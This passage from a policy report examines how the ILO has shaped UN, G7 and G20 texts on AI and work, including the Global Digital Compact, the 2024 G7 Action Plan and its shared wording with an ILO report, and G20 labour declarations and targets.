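The UN AI Advisory Body's chart of UN documents related to AI lists 23 binding instruments that may apply to AI. Six of them are ILO Conventions, more than any other organization has. Two of the six cover occupational safety and health, and the others cover the worst forms of child labour, discrimination, workers' representatives, and employment policy. The chart omits the main Conventions on freedom of association, collective bargaining and forced labour, although the Advisory Body does not claim that it is complete.

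A further 29 documents deal specifically with AI, and none is binding. Several are UNESCO's, including its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The ILO's only other entry is a 1990s code of practice on workers' personal data. This may partly explain why the Advisory Body thought first of UNESCO and the ITU. The ILO had more binding law than any other body, but as of 2024 none of it had been written with AI in mind. Convention No. 193 has since changed that for platform work.

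### The Global Digital Compact

Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after *Governing AI for Humanity* appeared. Negotiators already knew the Advisory Body's main proposals, and the Compact refers to one of them, a global fund. But a text box published that week could hardly have changed what negotiators had already agreed about work.

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* commits governments to training and retraining workers in occupations affected by digitalization and automation. In its more general passage on rights, governments recognize the need "to ensure human oversight of technology" in ways that advance "the full enjoyment of human rights". The ILO can rely on this passage because labour rights such as freedom of association are human rights, but a government can endorse it without thinking about workplaces.

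The Compact is more specific about institutions. According to slides by the UN AI Advisory Body, governments took up some of its recommendations. They agreed to create the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, and asked the Secretary-General for proposals on funding and on an office for digital cooperation. The passages on these four points do not mention work or the ILO.

No separate ILO submission on the Compact seems to be publicly available, so a line-by-line comparison with the final text isn't possible. The *UN Summit of the Future* page from eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes e-commerce in developing countries, lists the ILO among the partners that contributed but does not show what it proposed. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), which represents 200 million workers, filed its own paper, *Trade Unions Key Messages*.

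*Mind the AI Divide* is the closest substitute for an ILO submission. Both it and the Compact address training and poorer countries' access to AI. This is weak evidence that the ILO influenced the Compact, because almost every UN agency and most governments were asking for the same things. Collective bargaining over AI would have been a much clearer sign of ILO influence if the Compact had included it.

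### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the two bodies that the Compact had promised. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and first met in March 2026. UN employees cannot be members, so the ILO can contribute only by supplying research or answering questions.

The ILO could help the panel produce the "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" expected under the Compact, since few organizations have studied AI's effects on jobs in as many countries. If the panel studies employment, it will probably draw on the exposure index. The ILO's best-known figures do not cover surveillance or collective bargaining, so whether the panel also examines those subjects depends more on who its members are.

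The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and "all relevant stakeholders". The General Assembly scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue's topics include AI's social and economic implications, which could cover work, but work is not listed as a separate topic. Employers' and workers' organizations have votes in the ILO but not in the Dialogue, where they are stakeholders on the same footing as technology companies, universities and charities.

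Some civil society groups also saw a risk that the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence would neglect work, and they tried to put it on the agenda. In April 2026, the Latin American digital rights organization Derechos Digitales and several others responded to the Dialogue's consultation with *Joint Submission to the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper devoted to the future of work and workers. The ILO was not behind the submission.

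### The information society review and the ITU

The ILO has long been involved in the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process that began with summits in 2003 and 2005 and in which the ITU plays a leading part. The ILO is responsible for following up the WSIS goals on "e-employment", so it does not have to argue to be included.

Its message there dates back to the first summit. *Changes Proposed by the International Labour Office* (2003), the ILO's list of amendments to that summit's draft texts, asked for lifelong learning, vocational training and stronger tripartite social dialogue to help people adopt new technologies. It added, "The role of the ILO is fundamental in these domains."

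In 2025 governments held a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, known as WSIS+20. The ILO commented on a revised draft of the outcome document, which the General Assembly adopted that December. According to a summary by the civil society project CADE, *International Labour Organization input to Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document*, the ILO welcomed the draft's language on human rights and inclusion but wanted stronger commitments on labour throughout. It argued that AI should complement workers and not displace them, and it also raised workplace surveillance, the use of algorithms in hiring and management, and freedom of association.

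This goes further than anything the Advisory Body wrote about work. It is also the clearest case of the ILO commenting on a specific UN draft while governments could still change it, so it is a better test of the ILO's influence than *Mind the AI Divide*.

The ILO's practical work with the ITU is mostly about skills. In 2017 the two agencies launched a campaign to give five million young people digital skills for jobs by 2030. At the WSIS Forum in July 2025, the ILO held a session called *Empowering Workers in the Age of AI* on skills, changing jobs, workplace safety and inclusive learning. When the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development asked agencies for examples of successful uses of AI and data, the ILO (2025) cited a risk assessment tool it had helped develop for Albania's labour inspectorate.

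Skills are a natural subject for cooperation with a telecommunications agency, and few governments object to it. The example from Albania is more distinctive. If companies use software to manage millions of workers, inspectors will need good software too, and the ILO can help them get it without waiting for a new treaty.

### The Doha Political Declaration

In November 2025 governments met in Qatar for the Second World Summit for Social Development and adopted the Doha Political Declaration. The summit's three themes were ending poverty, full employment and decent work for all, and social integration. The ILO prepared for it with a report on the state of social justice, and Houngbo's Global Coalition for Social Justice used the summit to promote its work.

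The ILO has benefited from a UN social summit before. At the first World Summit for Social Development, in Copenhagen in 1995, governments promised to safeguard basic workers' rights. The ILO built on that promise in its 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work.

The Doha Declaration gives the ILO less to build on when it comes to AI. Decent work is central to the Declaration and AI is a small part of it, whereas the Compact gives AI the central place and decent work a small one. The officials who negotiate the two kinds of text often come from different ministries, so a commitment to decent work in the Declaration does not automatically carry over to the next round of talks on AI.

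## What has the ILO done with the G7 and G20 labour ministers?

The ILO gives the G7 and G20 labour ministers research before they negotiate and progress reports afterwards, but it has no vote on what they adopt. The ministers' fullest text on AI, a 2024 G7 action plan, shares several phrases with a report the ILO helped write. By 2025 the G20 ministers had almost dropped the subject, and by 2026 the G7 ministers had narrowed their new work on AI to training.

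### How a labour track works

The G7 is a group of seven large, rich democracies. The G20 also includes big emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India. Its labour ministers have met since 2010, according to the G20 Research Group's *G20 Meetings of Labour and Employment Ministers*. In both groups, a different country holds the presidency each year and largely chooses the topics.

Officials from the labour ministries do most of the negotiating in an employment working group. In 2023 they agreed on three policy documents over three sessions, according to India's Ministry of Labour and Employment (2023). The documents then went to the ministers for adoption and on to the leaders' summit. ThePrint reported that in Brazil a year later, the officials finished the text the day before the ministers arrived.

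The ILO has its best chance to shape a declaration before the drafting is finished. The G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Summary* (2023) lists six background reports, all of which the ILO wrote or co-wrote. Its main partner was the OECD, a research and policy organization of mostly rich countries. Together the reports covered the subjects of all three policy documents the ministers adopted. Whoever writes a background report has considerable influence over which options officials consider, although governments can ignore the advice.

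Unions and employers are outsiders here too. They send statements and meet ministers as engagement groups, called Labour 7 (L7) and Business 7 (B7) in the G7, and L20 and B20 in the G20.

### The G7 Action Plan of 2024

Houngbo joined the G7 labour ministers when they met in Cagliari in September 2024, under Italy's presidency. The first annex to the ministers' declaration, *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024), is an Action Plan on AI at work. The plan contains 27 actions under six headings: skills, automation and productivity, privacy and discrimination, health and autonomy, transparency and accountability, and social dialogue.

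The plan is not limited to platforms, so it covers far more people than Convention No. 193, including the nurse and the warehouse worker whom the Convention leaves out. Governments would encourage employers to disclose their use of AI to workers and job applicants, and to explain it on request. The ministers also wrote that employers should remain responsible for employment decisions that an AI system makes. This answers part of the accountability question that Houngbo later raised, but not whether the company that sold the system should share the blame. The plan also says that people who label data for AI should have "meaningful, well compensated jobs".

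However, the ministers described all this as "policy options for G7 members to consider" and attached no deadlines, budgets or numerical targets. An outsider could check a few of the options against national law, for example by looking at whether labour inspectors can impose effective sanctions. Most of the others involve "promoting" or "encouraging" something, which a government could do with very little action. The ministers gave their clearest assignment to the ILO and the OECD, which they asked to report on the G7's progress.

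Employers and unions both supported the plan. In a joint statement, *Shaping the advancement of Artificial Intelligence through social dialogue*, Labour 7 and Business 7 called it the first international initiative of its kind with a strong focus on labour. They welcomed the reporting role of the ILO and the OECD, and offered to supply details of company and sectoral agreements on AI. They also wanted governments to ensure that workers get a fair share of the productivity gains, and to set up tripartite bodies to monitor AI.

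Surprisingly, business representatives called for "regulatory frameworks and policies" that keep humans in control of AI. The German employers' federation has since argued against further EU legislation on AI at work, so the agreement will probably last only until someone proposes a specific law. The joint statement is compatible with both views because it doesn't say which rules should be binding.

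The unions were less satisfied in their own statement, *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*, published by TUAC, the trade union committee that advises the OECD. TUAC's general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, thought the plan described a fair way to introduce AI, but that ministers had "avoided being specific about what they will actually do". Her criticism is reasonable, since the plan is made up of options.

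### Did the ILO write part of the Action Plan?

In paragraph 8 of their declaration, the ministers took note of *Mind the AI Divide*, the joint UN and ILO report. They seem to have known the report well, since five passages in the declaration are very close to its wording. The closest match is a recommendation on consulting workers about AI. It begins with "Promote" in one text and "Promoting" in the other, and the next 19 words are identical except for the spelling of "organizations".

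| Subject | *Mind the AI Divide* | G7 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting workers | "the active involvement and consultation of workers and workers' organizations" | "the active involvement and consultation of workers and workers' organisations" |
| Retraining | "Leverage social dialogue and public-private partnerships to encourage training, reskilling and redeployment" | "Leveraging social dialogue and public-private partnerships to encourage training, reskilling and redeployment" |
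| Workers at risk | "employment support measures for workers most exposed to AI disruption" | "employment support measures for workers most exposed to AI related disruption" |
| Bargaining | "collective bargaining on the design, deployment and monitoring of AI" | "collective bargaining at all levels, including on the development, deployment and monitoring of AI" |
| Expertise | "the development of AI-related skills among social partners" | "the development of AI-related expertise and skills among social partners" |

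Five matches like these are not a coincidence. Either one text borrowed from the other, or both borrowed from a third.

The dates do not show which came first. The United Nations report cites a web page accessed on 9 June 2024, so work on the report was still under way then. The ministers adopted the Action Plan on 13 September, but drafts could have circulated among officials for months before that. ILO staff might have offered the wording to the G7 and then reused it in their own report, or they might have taken it from a G7 draft.

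Both could also draw on an older text. The OECD was advising the same working group and had already studied the subject, for instance in a chapter by Cazes (2023) in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence*. The Action Plan cites OECD surveys, not ILO research, for its claim that workers fare better when firms consult them about AI.

The idea was not unique to the ILO. Seven weeks before Cagliari, G20 ministers encouraged companies to consult workers when introducing digital technology, but in different words. The idea alone therefore does not show the ILO's influence. The shared wording is better evidence, and the most likely explanation for it is that ILO officials contributed to both texts. Proving this would require dated drafts from the working group.

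The G7 ministers also made small changes. They wanted redeployment of workers only "if needed", and they replaced bargaining over the "design" of AI with bargaining over its "development". But they kept collective bargaining, which the UN's Advisory Body left out when it adapted material from the same report. Labour ministries deal with unions regularly, so they probably found the term less controversial than the Advisory Body's technology experts did.

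### Canada's compendium

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Houngbo predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, according to an ILO news release. He drew on ILO data, but the ILO's exposure estimates leave out new jobs, so they cannot support his forecast. Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation argued more cautiously that the outcome depends on how countries manage the change, and that unions should be involved, Scoop reported. France also launched a Network of Observatories on AI and Work at the summit, which connects bodies that monitor AI's effects on jobs.

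Under Canada's presidency that year, the G7 labour ministers met online on 3 December. The G7 (2025) communiqué is about a page long. It launched the report that the ministers had requested in Cagliari, but its passage on AI does not mention social dialogue or workers' rights. Labour 7 (2025) regretted that ministers had not negotiated a formal declaration, and feared that the working group might not continue under France's presidency. In TUAC's *L7 demands G7 restore labour agenda* (2025), the unions warned that the whole labour track was "at serious risk".

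The ILO and the OECD wrote the progress report together. The G7's *Compendium of best practices* (2025) includes the ILO's exposure figures for the G7: 6.5% of jobs, or about 25 million, are highly exposed to generative AI, roughly double the global share. The compendium says AI is "likely" to transform another 28%, or 109 million jobs, and later describes the 6.5% as being at "high risk of automation". Both phrases go beyond what the ILO's index measures.

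Most of the compendium is a catalogue of national measures. Two of them show how different these can be:

- **Inspections in Germany.** The accident insurer for the construction industry uses AI to decide which companies to inspect, based on accident reports, past violations, training records and company data. Inspectors now find violations on 64% of visits. The compendium gives the increase as 29%, which would mean a previous rate of about 50%, or 35% if it means percentage points.
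- **Consultation in France.** The Labour Code requires companies to consult employee representatives before introducing any technology that could significantly affect working conditions. This applies to AI whether or not the company uses it to manage people.

The German figures show that inspectors waste fewer visits, which matters when inspectors are scarce, but not whether building sites have become safer. A system trained on past violations could also overlook companies that have never been inspected. The French rule is much closer to what the ILO recommends, because workers get a say before the company has paid for the system and built its routines around it.

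The compendium is a poor test of whether the Action Plan worked. Governments chose what to report in a questionnaire, and some of their examples are much older than the plan, including Britain's Equality Act of 2010. The ILO and the OECD did not rank the measures or judge which governments had done too little. The chapter on privacy and discrimination includes both the European Union's AI Act and a US commitment to avoid "overly burdensome AI regulation", and it is hard to see how both can be best practice. The compendium concludes that governments still need to evaluate what they have done.

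### France's presidency and the Évian summit

The unions' fear about 2026 proved too pessimistic. G7 labour ministers met on 9 June at the ILO's headquarters in Geneva, during the International Labour Conference. They reaffirmed the Action Plan, but their only new measure on AI was about skills. According to the G7 (2026) communiqué, they want workers to have access to lifelong training "with the view to expand the use of AI in the workplaces". They agreed to create a "G7 AI Training Hub", a website that will compare public and private training programmes across the G7.

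The OECD will host the hub. At the meeting, which took place in the ILO's building, the ministers asked both organizations to support future discussions in the working group but gave the ILO no separate task on AI.

Ministers gave the ILO's core subjects more support elsewhere in the communiqué. They called for countries to put the fundamental principles and rights at work into practice, and endorsed a voluntary toolkit for identifying forced labour in critical mineral mining. They presented these rights as a defence against unfair foreign competition and did not connect them to the use of AI in their own countries.

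The G7 ministers also did not mention Convention No. 193. At least four of the seven governments withheld their support when the Conference adopted it three days later, so the ministers could not have endorsed it jointly, however much the ILO helped with the text.

Houngbo also addressed the leaders, who met in Évian from 15 to 17 June. His *Ensuring decent work in the age of artificial intelligence* began from the 2024 Action Plan and repeated that AI is more likely to transform jobs than to eliminate them. This time he did not predict that AI would create more jobs than it destroys. He also wrote that AI would probably affect jobs more by changing business processes and the organization of work, particularly through AI agents, than by changing single tasks. This is an important concession because the ILO's exposure index is built entirely from tasks.

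His article in G7 France: The Évian Summit urged G7 members to act on skills, employment, job quality and working conditions in line with international labour standards. He also called for strong social dialogue and collective bargaining, and better evidence. These requests were broad, and he did not propose a target, a deadline or a date for the next progress report, which would have made it easier to tell whether governments had acted on them.

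AI had also become a lower priority for the unions. Labour 7's *Addressing global imbalances through social justice* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, about inequality. Unions and employers negotiated two joint texts for the June meeting, on fair competition and extreme weather, but ministers did not formally adopt either, according to TUAC's *Labour 7 calls on G7 leaders to back joint proposals* (2026). Ministers are therefore free to set aside joint work even when unions and employers agree, as the two sides had on AI in 2024.

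### The G20, where the numbers are about other things

Within two years, the G20 labour ministers went from not naming AI to giving it a full section, and then to mentioning it only in passing.

| Meeting | AI in the main text | Tasks for the ILO, mostly shared with the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Indore, India, July 2023 | Not named | Study a common classification of occupations by skill; help countries share information on social protection for platform workers; report on gender and youth goals |
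| Fortaleza, Brazil, July 2024 | A full section on benefits and risks, with a promise of guidelines | Improve data on women's employment and care work; complete the study on occupations |
| George, South Africa, July 2025 | One reference to the G20's AI principles of 2019 | Monitor a new youth target every year; keep reporting on women's work; complete the study on occupations, with a pilot by 2027 |

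The Fortaleza declaration is the strongest of the three on AI. In it, the G20 (2024) ministers recognized that employers can use technology for surveillance, that algorithms can discriminate in hiring and pay, and that a lack of human oversight threatens decent work. TUAC welcomed the result in *G20 LEMM Declaration aligns with trade union demands*. The IOE, the international employers' organization, described AI as a central theme of the meeting.

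The ministers promised in Fortaleza to establish guidelines on AI and automation in the workplace, with a focus on preventing discrimination. They wanted to base these on principles from the OECD and UNESCO, and gave the ILO no role in writing them. For platform work, by contrast, they referred to the ILO's upcoming negotiations on a standard. As with the Advisory Body, the ILO's lack of a recent standard on AI was probably one reason it was left out.

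A year later, the G20 (2025) declaration from South Africa did not mention the guidelines. It referred to AI only in a passage on digital technology and social protection. The ministers acknowledged the risk that digital systems could exclude vulnerable people from benefits, but no longer discussed surveillance or biased algorithms.

They were much more precise about women and young people:

- **Women in work.** In 2014 G20 leaders agreed to cut the gap between men's and women's labour force participation by 25% by 2025. About half of the members were on track in 2025, and ministers set a new goal of 25% by 2030, measured from 2012.
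- **Women's pay.** Ministers encouraged countries to reduce the gender wage gap by 15% by 2035, compared with 2022.
- **Young people.** By 2030, members are to cut the share of 15- to 29-year-olds who are not in work, education or training by 5% from its 2024 level.

Some of these targets are modest. A country where 10% of young people are out of work and education only has to reduce that share to 9.5%. But the ILO and the OECD can publish the numbers each year, and a government that misses its target has to explain why. The ministers have never set a target on AI.

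One reason is that the data are missing. Countries have measured employment and pay for decades, but few could say how many workers an algorithm manages, or how many were consulted before it was introduced. The ILO could help by developing standard questions for national labour force surveys. The bigger obstacle is that governments disagree about whether success with AI means faster adoption or stronger protection, whereas they agree on which way women's employment should go. Any target they set would probably be for adoption, since the OECD already tracks how many firms use AI. A target for consulting workers would fit the ILO's aims better, and the Action Plan's wording would be a good starting point.

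The ministers who met in South Africa looked forward to continuing this work under the United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026. It is unclear whether the labour ministers met that year. The United States will also hold the G7 presidency in 2027, when the unions want the employment working group to meet again.

The United States has also caused the ILO's financial crisis by not paying its contributions. In April 2026 Labour 7 urged the G7 to give the ILO "adequate financial and political support", without naming the United States. The ministers' communiqué in June did not mention the ILO's funding. The ministers' requests for data and monitoring take staff time, and further job cuts would make it harder for the ILO to provide the research and progress reports that give it a place in these meetings.
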